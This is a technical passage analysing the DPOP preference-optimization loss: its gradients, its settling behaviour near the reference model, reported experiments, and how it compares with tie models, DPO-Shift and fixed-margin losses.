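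In the previous section's shared-ending example, DPO pushed a shared token's score up by 0.01 and down by 0.05. An active penalty with $\lambda = 5$ multiplies the upward push by six, to 0.06, which slightly exceeds the downward push. If the token's probability after the rejected word were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the downward push would be 0.07 and the token would still become less likely.

The stronger pull on the chosen response can also raise the rejected one, because their gradients overlap. The next table takes the three rejected gradients from the previous section, again with $g_w = (1, 0)$, and applies the formulas above with $\lambda = 5$ and the penalty active:

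| $g_l$ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | +5.50 C | +1.75 C | +3.75 C |
| (1.5, 1) | +4.50 C | +5.75 C | −1.25 C |
| (0.5, 0.2) | +5.50 C | +2.71 C | +2.79 C |

The chosen response gains in every row, including the middle one, where DPO lowered it. The rejected response gains too, and in the middle row it gains more, so the gap between the responses shrinks. A small DPO step on one pair never narrows this gap. DPOP steps always increase the penalized margin instead, and they can do so by restoring the chosen response's likelihood even when the gap narrows.

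### A general analysis of regularized losses

Razin and colleagues study a wider family of losses that give the chosen and rejected log-probabilities different weights. They place DPOP in this family and note that its extra weight applies only while the chosen response's log-probability is below its initial value. Their analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and covers a single pair whose responses differ in their first token.

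They prove that the rate of change of the chosen response's log-probability has two parts. One is the rate that the original loss would produce at the same parameters, multiplied by a positive factor. The other is a multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$, which is positive whenever the chosen response has the larger weight. Putting DPOP's weights into their formula gives an extra term of

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|g_w\|^2$$

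which is the same addition as in the one-step calculation. The result says that the penalty pushes the chosen response upward. It doesn't say that this response must rise, since the original loss may push it down harder.

Razin and colleagues also analyze losses that add a separate likelihood term for the chosen response, with weight $\alpha$. The extra term is $\alpha\|g_w\|^2$. It has no factor of $\sigma(-m)$, so it isn't scaled down even after the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. DPOP's extra term shrinks as the penalized margin grows, because the penalty is inside the log-sigmoid.

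They are cautious about relying on either kind of change. In their safety experiments, removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented harmful displacement better than adding a likelihood term did.

### Other pairs in the batch

The one-pair condition doesn't guarantee that a chosen response rises in real training, where each step combines the gradients of many pairs. For pair $i$, the change is approximately

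$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w^{i} \mid x^{i}) \approx \sum_j C_j\,\big(a_j\, g_w^{i} \cdot g_w^{j} - g_w^{i} \cdot g_l^{j}\big)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs $j$ in the batch, including pair $i$ itself, and $a_j$ is 1 or $1+\lambda$ depending on whether pair $j$'s own penalty is active.

Suppose pair 1 has the gradients from the middle row of the table, so its chosen response gains $4.5C$ from its own term. Let pair 2 have a chosen gradient of (−1, 0) and a rejected gradient of (0.5, 1), with its penalty also active and the same $C$. Pair 2 contributes $(6 \times (-1) - 0.5)C = -6.5C$, so pair 1's chosen response loses $2C$ overall. Without a penalty on pair 2, the coefficient of its contribution would have been −1.5. The penalty on one pair can therefore make another pair's chosen response less likely.

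Contradictory labels are one source of such conflicts. Razin and colleagues show that if one prompt's chosen token is another prompt's rejected token, training on the second prompt usually lowers the chosen token's probability on the first. This depends on the prompts' hidden embeddings having a positive dot product, which they found for every pair of prompts in one subset of the Persona dataset, in all three models they tested.

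### The worked pair with λ = 5

The earlier example had log-ratios of −4 and −20, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gave implicit rewards of −0.4 and −2.0 and a DPO margin of 1.6. Since $r_w$ is negative, the penalty is $5 \times 0.4 = 2.0$ and the penalized margin is

$$m = 6 \times (-0.4) - (-2.0) = -0.4$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.91$, compared with 0.18 under DPO. Training has raised the loss on this pair above its starting value of 0.69.

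The gradient coefficients also change. The coefficient on $g_w$ is the pull on the chosen response, and the coefficient on $g_l$ is the push on the rejected one. Under DPO both are $0.1 \times \sigma(-1.6) \approx 0.017$. Under DPOP the weight is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$, so the pull is $0.1 \times 6 \times 0.60 \approx 0.36$ and the push is $0.1 \times 0.60 \approx 0.060$. The pull is about 21 times stronger than under DPO, and the push about 3.6 times stronger. The push grows because the negative margin makes the loss as steep as for a wrongly ranked pair, even though the implicit rewards still rank this pair correctly.

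DPO couldn't distinguish this pair from two others with the same margin. DPOP can:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | DPO margin | Penalized margin | DPOP loss | Pull on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| −4 | −20 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.060 |
| −40 | −56 | 1.6 | −18.4 | 18.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The values in the last row are close to the maximum. Since $\sigma(-m)$ can't exceed 1, the pull never exceeds $\beta(1+\lambda) = 0.6$, however far the chosen response's likelihood has fallen.

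### No penalty before a fall

When training begins, the model and the reference are identical, so $r_w = 0$ and the penalty is zero for every pair. DPOP can therefore correct a fall in the chosen response's probability only on the steps after it happens. This delay should matter little at ordinary step sizes, since even a small fall activates the full factor of $1+\lambda$.

The delay matters more when the chosen response has first become more likely, as happened in *ACPO*'s experiments. Under DPOP, a response with a log-ratio of +6 could lose all of that gain before the penalty had any effect, because the penalty applies only when the response's probability falls below the reference model's.

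### Settling at the reference level

The kink at $r_w = 0$ can keep a chosen response's log-probability near the reference level, alternately falling and jumping back up. With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (1.5, 1)$ again, there is no penalty while the log-probability is above the reference level, and each step changes it by $-0.5C$. Once it falls below that level, the penalty applies and a step changes it by $+4.5C$, after which it can start falling again.

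About nine downward steps offset one upward step, so the penalty is active in roughly one step in ten. The value of $C$ changes little between these steps because the margin has no jump at the kink. Over ten steps, the rejected response changes by $9 \times (-1.75C) + 5.75C = -10C$, so it keeps becoming less likely while the chosen response stays near its reference probability.

Whether a response settles like this depends on how much the gradients overlap:

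| Overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen response above the reference level | Chosen response below it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | rises | rises | climbs above the reference level |
| Between $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ and $(1+\lambda)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | falls | rises | settles near the reference level |
| More than $(1+\lambda)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | falls | falls | falls despite the penalty |

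This calculation covers one pair with fixed gradients, and real gradients change during training. It still suggests a limit on what tuning $\lambda$ can achieve. A larger $\lambda$ widens the middle range and keeps more chosen responses from falling. It doesn't move any response from the middle range to the top one, because the penalty disappears as soon as the response is back at its reference level. Developers who want the model to learn to produce the chosen responses, such as expert solutions to mathematics problems, may need to do more than increase $\lambda$.

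### Fading when the rejected response is very unlikely

The penalty lies inside the log-sigmoid, so a large enough fall in the rejected response can cancel it. Keep the chosen response's log-ratio at −4 and let the rejected one's fall further:

| Log-ratio, rejected | Penalized margin | Pull on chosen, DPOP | Pull on chosen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.4 | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| −50 | 2.6 | 0.041 | 0.0010 |
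| −100 | 7.6 | 0.0003 | 0.000007 |

In the last row, the chosen response is still 55 times less likely than under the reference model, but training on this pair does almost nothing to raise its probability. DPOP's pull remains about 44 times stronger than DPO's, though both are close to zero.

In DPO, the loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by 1. In DPOP with $\lambda = 5$, the rejected response's log-probability must fall by 6 to offset a fall of 1 in the chosen response's. So whenever a pair's DPOP loss is below its starting value of 0.69, the chosen response has lost less than a sixth as much log-probability as the rejected one, whereas DPO only requires it to have lost less than the rejected one.

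The penalty would stay near full strength if the chosen response's likelihood fell as far as it has in DPO training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, a pair with the average log-ratios that Mouiche and Bahi measured, −11.90 for the chosen response and −26.35 for the rejected one, would have a penalized margin of −4.5 and a pull of 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.6. The pull fades mostly when the fall is small. If the chosen response's log-ratio is −1 and the rejected one's is −60, the margin is 5.4 and the pull is about 0.003, so the chosen response can stay slightly below its reference level indefinitely.

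### Loss maps from *Rethinking DPO*

Cho and colleagues criticize DPOP for leaving DPO's basic problem in place. They plot each loss as a contour map for a pair whose chosen and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference model. DPO's loss is lowest where the rejected response's probability is close to zero, whatever the chosen response's probability. DPOP's loss matches DPO's when the chosen response's probability is above 0.4 and is much higher below that, but it is still lowest where the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

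From this they conclude that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero, and that the loss still permits a solution in which the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any probability above zero. The second conclusion is correct and is the limit of the fading described above. The first depends on whether probability is measured on a linear or logarithmic scale. If the chosen response's probability halves from 0.4 to 0.2, the rejected response must become $2^6 = 64$ times less likely to keep the loss at its starting value. Its probability then falls from 0.1 to about 0.0016, which is a short distance on a map with linear probability axes but a drop of 4.2 in log-probability.

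Such a fall is easy to achieve in training, so the loss allows the chosen response's probability to halve. Halving could be serious for a one-word answer, but in a 100-token response it lowers the typical token's probability by 0.7%.

Cho and colleagues also note that, in both DPO and DPOP, the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. They argue that updates therefore become unbounded as this probability approaches zero. This objection seems weaker because training changes the network's parameters, not the probability directly, and the probability's gradient with respect to those parameters is $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,g_l$. The two factors cancel, so the coefficient on $g_l$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which is at most 0.1 in these settings and shrinks as the margin grows. The better reason for concern is the damage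 that many ordinary updates can do to other responses, which Mouiche and Bahi measured.

### The toy experiment

Cho and colleagues tested where each loss leads after long training, using a small task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. The model was a randomly initialized network with two layers and 32 hidden units. In the main text, each prompt has one preference pair, and the other two responses never appear in the data. An appendix describes two chosen and two rejected responses per prompt, which would leave none outside the data. The figure matches the main text because it marks two responses outside the data for each prompt.

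Under DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both converged to zero, leaving all the probability on responses absent from the data. Under DPOP, the rejected response's probability also went to zero, but the chosen response's probability changed little. For one prompt, it ended almost the same as under the reference model. Most of the probability lost by the rejected response went to responses outside the data, most visibly on two of the four prompts. Adding a likelihood term to DPO raised the chosen response's probability, as did Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues' proposed alternative.

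The settling argument predicts this result. DPO lowered the probabilities of the chosen responses, so without a penalty they would have kept falling, and DPOP held them near the point where the penalty begins. The experiment also shows why keeping the chosen response likely may not be enough on its own. If a chosen response's probability stays at 0.4 and the rejected one's drops from 0.1 to 0, that 0.1 has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those responses are good.

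### Training curves for a language model

Cho and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1% of the UltraFeedback data, about 640 pairs, for 100 epochs. To make the differences between methods easy to see, they used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 50 to 100 times higher than in their main experiments. They ran each method once.

DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, but those of the rejected responses fell more steeply. DPOP made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Both of DPOP's changes were small compared with those from DPO plus a likelihood term, which drove the chosen responses towards a probability of 1.

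Cho and colleagues report that DPOP also kept the model closer to the reference, with a KL divergence of 240 after 100 epochs, compared with 372 for DPO. A divergence of 240 is still large, although they describe the DPOP model as closely aligned with the reference. In one example, they asked both models to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$ for $X$. The DPO model kept repeating the same line of algebra. The DPOP model wrote a tidy solution in numbered steps, but it calculated 12 − 3 as 8 and concluded that $X$ is 0.8.

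### Why the toy and the language model differ

With DPOP, the likelihood of the chosen responses stayed flat in the toy task but rose in the language model, whereas DPO lowered it in both. Cho and colleagues say they designed the toy task to reveal the endpoint of each loss, and that language models tend to stay closer to the reference model even under aggressive training. That explains why the changes were more extreme in the toy task, but not why DPOP made the chosen responses more likely in the language model. Cho and colleagues don't test any explanation for that increase.

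The rise may come from averaging over pairs. DPO can lower the average log-probability of chosen responses while raising the log-probabilities of many of them. Suppose DPO would lower half of these log-probabilities by 10 and raise the other half by 4, for an average change of −3. If DPOP holds the first half at the reference level and the other half still rises by 4, the average change becomes +2, even though no response rises more than it would have under DPO.

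Another possibility is that training on one pair makes the chosen responses in other pairs more likely. An active penalty gives the chosen response six times the weight of the rejected one, which makes the update similar to supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses. If the chosen responses in a dataset have a common style, raising the likelihood of those that have fallen may also raise the likelihood of those that haven't. The high learning rate could add to this, since a large corrective step can raise a response's likelihood well above its reference level. The toy task has only four prompts and no shared wording, so it offers much less room for such effects.

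The two experiments also use different scales. A response with a reference probability of 0.4 can gain at most 0.92 in log-probability, because its probability can't exceed 1. A long response with a log-probability of −250 can gain 50 and still be extremely unlikely, so a visible rise in the language model's curves doesn't mean the model became likely to write the chosen responses.

The distribution of $r_w$ across training pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If averaging is responsible, many values should cluster around zero, with the rest spread above it. If the pairs raise each other, most values should be clearly above zero, including those for pairs whose chosen responses became less likely under DPO.

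## What preference model the penalised loss implies

DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a judge picks the chosen response. DPOP replaces $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ with $\sigma(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0,-r_w))$. The new quantity also lies between 0 and 1, but that alone doesn't make it a probability of preference. Cho and colleagues treat the extra term as a penalty and don't derive a model of choice from it. The derivations below come from the formulas, not from a published analysis, except where a source is named.

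### The sum-to-one test

If a judge must pick one of two responses, $a$ or $b$, the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1. Applying DPOP's formula in each order gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r_a - r_b - \lambda\max(0,-r_a)\big), \qquad P(b \succ a) = \sigma\big(r_b - r_a - \lambda\max(0,-r_b)\big)$$

Two values of the logistic function sum to 1 only when their arguments sum to 0. Here the arguments sum to

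$$-\lambda\,\big[\max(0,-r_a) + \max(0,-r_b)\big]$$

which is 0 only if both rewards are non-negative. If either reward is negative, the two probabilities sum to less than 1.

For the worked pair, with rewards −0.4 and −2.0 and $\lambda = 5$, the sigmoid arguments are −0.4 and −11.6. The probabilities are 0.401 and about 0.00001, so their sum is 0.599 short of 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives 0.832 and 0.168.

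Most pairs will fail this test during training. They all pass at the start, when every reward is zero, but training is supposed to make rejected responses less likely, and one negative reward is enough to fail. Even a pair with rewards of 0.6 and −1.0, which has no penalty in the loss, gets probabilities of 0.832 and 0.001. The problem doesn't show up in the loss, which uses only the first probability.

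### Missing probability as a tie

The missing probability might belong to a third outcome, in which the judge picks neither response. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) brings two existing statistical models of this outcome into DPO.

Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie unless one item seems better by more than some threshold. With worths $p_i$ and $p_j$ and a constant $\nu \geq 1$,

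$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \nu\,p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \tau), \qquad \tau = \log \nu$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the case $\tau = 0$. Suppose the judge perceives each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that $\sigma(r_i - r_j - \tau)$ is then the probability that the perceived reward of $i$ exceeds that of $j$ by more than $\tau$.

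Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a term for ties to the denominator:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + 2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

This version reduces to Bradley-Terry when $\nu = 0$. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities equal to the ratio of the worths, a condition called Luce's choice axiom.

DPOP has Rao and Kupper's form, with a threshold of $\lambda\max(0,-r_a)$ for a win by $a$ and $\lambda\max(0,-r_b)$ for a win by $b$. In the worked pair, $a$ wins if its perceived lead is more than 2, and $b$ wins if its perceived lead is more than 10. Any result in between is a tie. These three outcomes don't overlap and their probabilities sum to 1, so the model is coherent.

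A judge might also decline to choose because both responses are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response. They give this "outside option" a reward of 0, so response $a$ wins with probability $e^{r_a}/(1 + e^{r_a} + e^{r_b})$. DPOP resembles this model in that low rewards make a decision less likely.

The next table shows the results of all five models on the worked pair, before and after adding 3 to both rewards. It uses the same values of $\nu$ as Chen, Yang and colleagues, which make equally good responses tie half the time.

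| Model | Rewards −0.4 and −2.0: $a$ / $b$ / neither | Rewards 2.6 and 1.0: $a$ / $b$ / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.832 / 0.168 / 0 | 0.832 / 0.168 / 0 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 0.623 / 0.063 / 0.314 | 0.623 / 0.063 / 0.314 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 0.476 / 0.096 / 0.428 | 0.476 / 0.096 / 0.428 |
| Outside option | 0.371 / 0.075 / 0.554 | 0.784 / 0.158 / 0.058 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.401 / 0.00001 / 0.599 | 0.832 / 0.168 / 0 |

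DPOP and the outside-option model depend on the level of the rewards, whereas the two tie models depend only on the gap between them. But in the outside-option model, $a$ is about five times as likely to win as $b$ at either level. In DPOP the ratio is about 44,000 at the lower level, because the threshold is much higher for the weaker response.

### Why the tie reading fails

DPOP's model oddly predicts that two responses with non-negative rewards never tie, however similar they are. Real ties don't fit this pattern. For example, *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which builds another version of DPO on Rao and Kupper's model, shows a pair from UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 gave both answers a score of 8.5. Both correctly describe the dancer Ninette de Valois's career, and they differ mainly in wording and format.

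Training on labeled ties exposes a worse problem. From the formulas above, DPOP's probability of a tie is

$$P(a \sim b) = \big(e^{\tau_a + \tau_b} - 1\big)\,P(a \succ b)\,P(b \succ a)$$

where $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ are the two thresholds. When training begins, both thresholds are zero, so the probability of a tie is zero and a single tied pair would have infinite loss. The only way to make that loss finite is to push at least one of the responses below its reference probability, which is what DPOP is meant to prevent.

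Chen, Yang and colleagues built DPO-RK, a version of DPO that uses Rao and Kupper's model and doesn't have this difficulty. At the start of training, it gives every pair a tie probability of one half. Its loss for a tied pair pulls the reward margin towards zero, which doesn't require either response to become less likely. They also built DPO-D, which uses Davidson's model and works similarly.

They tested these losses on translation, treating the two different translations of a sentence with the closest quality scores as a tie. With $\beta = 0.1$, a DPO model trained only on clear preferences recognized 33% of held-out ties under Rao and Kupper's rule, while a DPO-RK model trained on both kinds of pair recognized 72%. The DPO-RK model recognized fewer of the clear preferences, 75% compared with 87%. So a tie model can learn from ties, but it needs examples of them. *Reward Learning From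 Preference With Ties* (2024) warns that when judges see some pairs as tied, fitting a model without ties biases the measured strength of their preferences. Its experiments had no human-labeled ties because they are expensive to collect.

DPOP trains only on pairs with a winner. If judges had declared ties and developers had discarded them, the right probability would be the chance that $a$ wins given that there is a winner. For the worked pair this is $0.401/(0.401 + 0.00001) \approx 0.99998$. The loss would be about 0.00002, and training would do almost nothing to restore the chosen response's likelihood. The tie reading therefore removes the correction DPOP is meant to provide, unless every pair in the dataset could have been a tie but none was.

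A Bradley-Terry model with different rewards can't reproduce the decided comparisons either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for this. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$ must sum to zero for any three responses. Take three responses with rewards 0, −0.4 and −2.0. Under DPOP with $\lambda = 5$, the log-odds are 1.97 for the first over the second, 10.69 for the second over the third and −11.87 for the third over the first. They sum to 0.79, so no set of rewards fits.

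Judges may also decline to choose because two responses are too different to compare. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of choice that allows this kind of abstention. One of its axioms is that nobody abstains when offered two copies of the same thing. DPOP violates this axiom. For example, a response with reward −0.4 beats a copy of itself with probability $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, so neither copy wins with probability 0.76. Rao and Kupper's model also violates the axiom, but its undecided cases are ties, and a judge should call two identical items equal.

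### Bending both rewards

There is a simple way to make the probabilities sum to 1 without adding a third outcome: treat both responses alike. Define

$$h(r) = r - \lambda\max(0,-r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \geq 0 \\ (1+\lambda)\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

DPOP's penalized margin is $h(r_w) - r_l$, so it bends only the chosen reward. Bending both gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(h(r_a) - h(r_b)\big)$$

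This is a true Bradley-Terry model with rewards $h(r_a)$ and $h(r_b)$. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the reward difference, so the two probabilities always sum to 1, and every cycle sum is zero.

The trouble is what this does to training. The gradient of each reward now has its own multiplier, either 1 or $1+\lambda$. The table gives the multipliers on $g_w$ and $g_l$ for $\lambda = 5$, leaving out the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is each loss's own margin:

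| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO | DPOP | Both rewards bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| positive | negative | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 6 |
| negative | positive | 1 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| negative | negative | 1 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 6 and 6 |

Successful training produces pairs like those in the second row, with a positive chosen reward and a negative rejected one. On such a pair, the symmetric loss pushes the rejected response down six times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. A small step then lowers the chosen response's probability when $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2/6$. This condition is much easier to meet than DPO's, which is $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$, so the symmetric loss is more likely than DPO to cause the original problem.

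If both rewards are negative, the symmetric loss is DPO with $\beta$ six times larger. In the worked pair, the bent rewards are −2.4 and −12, which gives a margin of 9.6 and a loss of 0.00007. The pull on the chosen response is about 0.00004, compared with 0.017 under DPO and 0.36 under DPOP. The pair therefore counts as almost perfectly learned, and the symmetric loss does little to restore the chosen response's probability.

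### The penalty as a regularizer

A regularizer is a term that developers add to a loss to discourage certain solutions, whether or not the data are evidence against them. If DPOP's extra term is read as a regularizer, judges still choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and developers add the term only because they want to keep chosen responses likely. This reading fits how Cho and colleagues describe the method and implies no false prediction about ties.

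It is an unusual regularizer, though, because it fades as the rejected response becomes less likely. Writing $d = r_w - r_l$ for the DPO margin and $\tau$ for the penalty, the amount that DPOP adds to DPO's loss is

$$\log\frac{1 + e^{\tau - d}}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

For the worked pair this is 0.73, but it would be 0.0004 if the rejected response's log-ratio were −100. A penalty outside the log-sigmoid would leave the Bradley-Terry likelihood unchanged and add the same amount to the loss whenever the chosen response's log-probability fell by the same amount below the reference model's.

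Under this reading, $\sigma(m)$ is not a predicted preference. For the worked pair it is 0.40, which as a prediction would mean that most judges prefer the rejected response, but the Bradley-Terry prediction is still 0.83. Preference accuracy should also use the unpenalized margin.

Giving up a Bradley-Terry interpretation does not by itself invalidate the loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that a wide family of reward and loss functions is compatible with any of the choice models in their theory, so a designer needn't justify a loss by one particular model of human choice. The DPO extensions they cover include fixed margins and length corrections.

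However, DPOP loses DPO's guarantee that a small step on one pair never narrows the gap between the two responses. The previous section showed that DPOP steps can narrow it. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves this guarantee for many losses that depend on the responses' scores only through their difference. It excludes DPOP because DPOP's loss also depends on an individual score.

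### DPO-Shift and DPOP

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, change the Bradley-Terry model in another way. They multiply the rejected reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - f\,r_l)$$

They want to weaken the conflict between chosen and rejected responses with similar meanings. In one UltraFeedback pair they quote, both responses are "Female." Lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's, so they reduce the weight on the rejected response. They can keep $f$ fixed or change it steadily during training, and they recommend values close to 1 to limit the loss of reward margin.

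Where DPOP's penalty is active, the two methods have the same form. The penalized margin can be rewritten as

$$(1+\lambda)\,r_w - r_l = (1+\lambda)\left(r_w - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,r_l\right)$$

Since both implicit rewards are proportional to $\beta$, the factor outside the bracket simply rescales it. DPOP with an active penalty is therefore DPO-Shift with

$$f = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} \qquad \text{and } \beta \text{ multiplied by } 1+\lambda$$

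Setting $\lambda = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives $f = 1/6$ and a new $\beta$ of 0.6. The margin for the worked pair is then $0.6 \times (-4) - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.6 \times (-20) = -0.4$, the same as before.

The usual DPO-Shift setting of $f = 0.95$ corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.05$, a hundredth of the usual DPOP value. DPO-Shift also applies its weight to every pair, whereas DPOP returns to plain DPO once the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. DPOP can therefore use a much larger correction without weakening the push on rejected responses in every pair.

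DPO-Shift fails the sum-to-one test more badly than DPOP. The sigmoid arguments for the two orders of a response pair sum to $(1-f)(r_a + r_b)$, so the probabilities sum to 1 only if the rewards are exact opposites. When the rewards have a positive sum, the total exceeds 1. For example, with rewards 0.6 and 0.4 and $f = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.599 and 0.525, which sum to 1.124. A judge can't prefer each response to the other, and allowing ties doesn't fix the model because a tie would need a negative probability to bring the total back to 1. DPO-Shift also makes more sense as a way to change the gradients than as a description of judges.

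### The prompt constant no longer cancels

DPO never has to compute $\beta \log Z(x)$, because this term cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. This is why Guo and colleagues call dependence on the difference alone "crucial". If we write $c$ for this term, the full rewards are $R_w = r_w + c$ and $R_l = r_l + c$.

If the two rewards have different weights, something is left over:

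$$R_w - f R_l = r_w - f r_l + (1-f)\,c$$

$$(1+\lambda)R_w - R_l = (1+\lambda)\,r_w - r_l + \lambda c$$

The first line is DPO-Shift and the second is DPOP with an active penalty. In DPOP, the constant also changes where the penalty starts, because $R_w < 0$ means $r_w < -c$. Yang, Jiang and colleagues include $\log Z(x)$ when they define the reward but omit it from the DPO-Shift loss, and DPOP's formula omits it too. Both losses are easy to compute only because they set $c$ to zero.

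The choice has large effects. This table takes the worked pair, whose implicit rewards are −0.4 and −2.0, and applies DPOP's formula to the full rewards for three values of $c$:

| $c$ | Full rewards | Bradley-Terry probability | DPOP penalty | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 and −3.0 | 0.83 | 7.0 | 5.40 |
| 0 | −0.4 and −2.0 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| +1 | 0.6 and −1.0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.18 |

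All three rows predict the same choices, so comparisons between responses cannot show which row is right, however many are collected. DPOP gives zero reward a meaning because the penalty begins there, but that meaning comes from the developer rather than the preference data.

### Zero at the reference level

Setting $c = 0$ is a legitimate convention because it selects the only version of the reward that has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It leaves open whether a good chosen response should have a positive reward in that version.

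At RLHF's optimum, a response with full reward $R$ has an implicit reward of $R - \beta\log Z(x)$. The response is at least as likely as under the reference model only if

$$R(x,y) \;\geq\; \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{R(x,y')/\beta}\big]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses, but the exponential gives the best ones much more weight. It is never below the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the reward of the best response the reference model can produce.

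Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses to a prompt have reward 0 and nearly all the rest have reward 1. The average reward is about 0.1, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the level on the right is about 0.77. A rare response with reward 0.6 is much better than average, and most judges would prefer it to a response with reward 0. But the optimal RLHF policy makes it about 5.5 times less likely than the reference model does, because it moves probability to the responses with reward 1. DPOP would penalize that policy if the rare response were the chosen one in a pair.

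Setting the zero at "as likely as under the reference" therefore assumes that each chosen response reaches this demanding level, or that the developer wants to keep it likely even if it doesn't. This assumption is reasonable when the chosen response correctly solves a problem that the reference model usually gets wrong, but much less so when the response was only preferred to one poor alternative.

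With suitable data, the reward's zero could reflect quality. In Rho and Lee's model, a positive reward means that a response is more likely to be accepted than rejected when offered alone. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts, and they expect it to be stricter for factual questions than for creative ones. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its developers used the label only to remove those pairs. Even with such data, the fact that a response is acceptable doesn't necessarily mean it should become more likely. In the example above, judges might accept the response with reward 0.6, but RLHF would still favor the better ones.

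### Constant margins

Some other losses subtract a margin that doesn't depend on the chosen reward. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use a fixed margin $\gamma > 0$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$$

SimPO replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, and needs no reference model. ODPO, from Amini and colleagues, keeps DPO's rewards and gives each pair its own offset. The offset grows with the difference between the responses' quality scores, so a much better response needs a larger reward margin over the other.

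These losses also fail the sum-to-one test, since the two arguments sum to $-2\gamma$ rather than zero. But they can be read as a model that allows ties, because the threshold is the same whichever response wins, as in Rao and Kupper's model. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that ODPO with a fixed offset matches DPO-RK on pairs with a clear winner. The prompt constant also cancels, because with a constant margin the loss still depends on the rewards only through $r_w - r_l$.

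SimPO's margin always counts against the winner, which makes it a threshold for winning. Meng and colleagues mention that Bradley-Terry models call such a margin a "home advantage", but the comparison is slightly misleading because a home team has its advantage whether it wins or loses. The bonus for one side is then a handicap for the other, and the probabilities still sum to 1.

A constant margin can't do DPOP's job, however. Give the worked pair a fixed offset of 2.0, equal to its DPOP penalty. The margin is again −0.4 and the loss is again 0.91, but the gradients differ:

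| Loss | Margin | Loss value | Pull on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| DPO with a fixed offset of 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.060 |

The offset makes the whole step larger without changing its direction. Any loss that depends on DPO's implicit rewards only through $r_w - r_l$ has a gradient that is a multiple of $g_w - g_l$, so whenever a step widens the margin, the chosen response becomes less likely under exactly the same condition as in DPO. To change that condition for a single pair, a loss must depend on the level of at least one reward, and the prompt constant then no longer cancels. DPOP depends on the level of the chosen reward, which protects the chosen response but also makes the loss depend on an arbitrary zero.

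## Which policies the penalised loss selects

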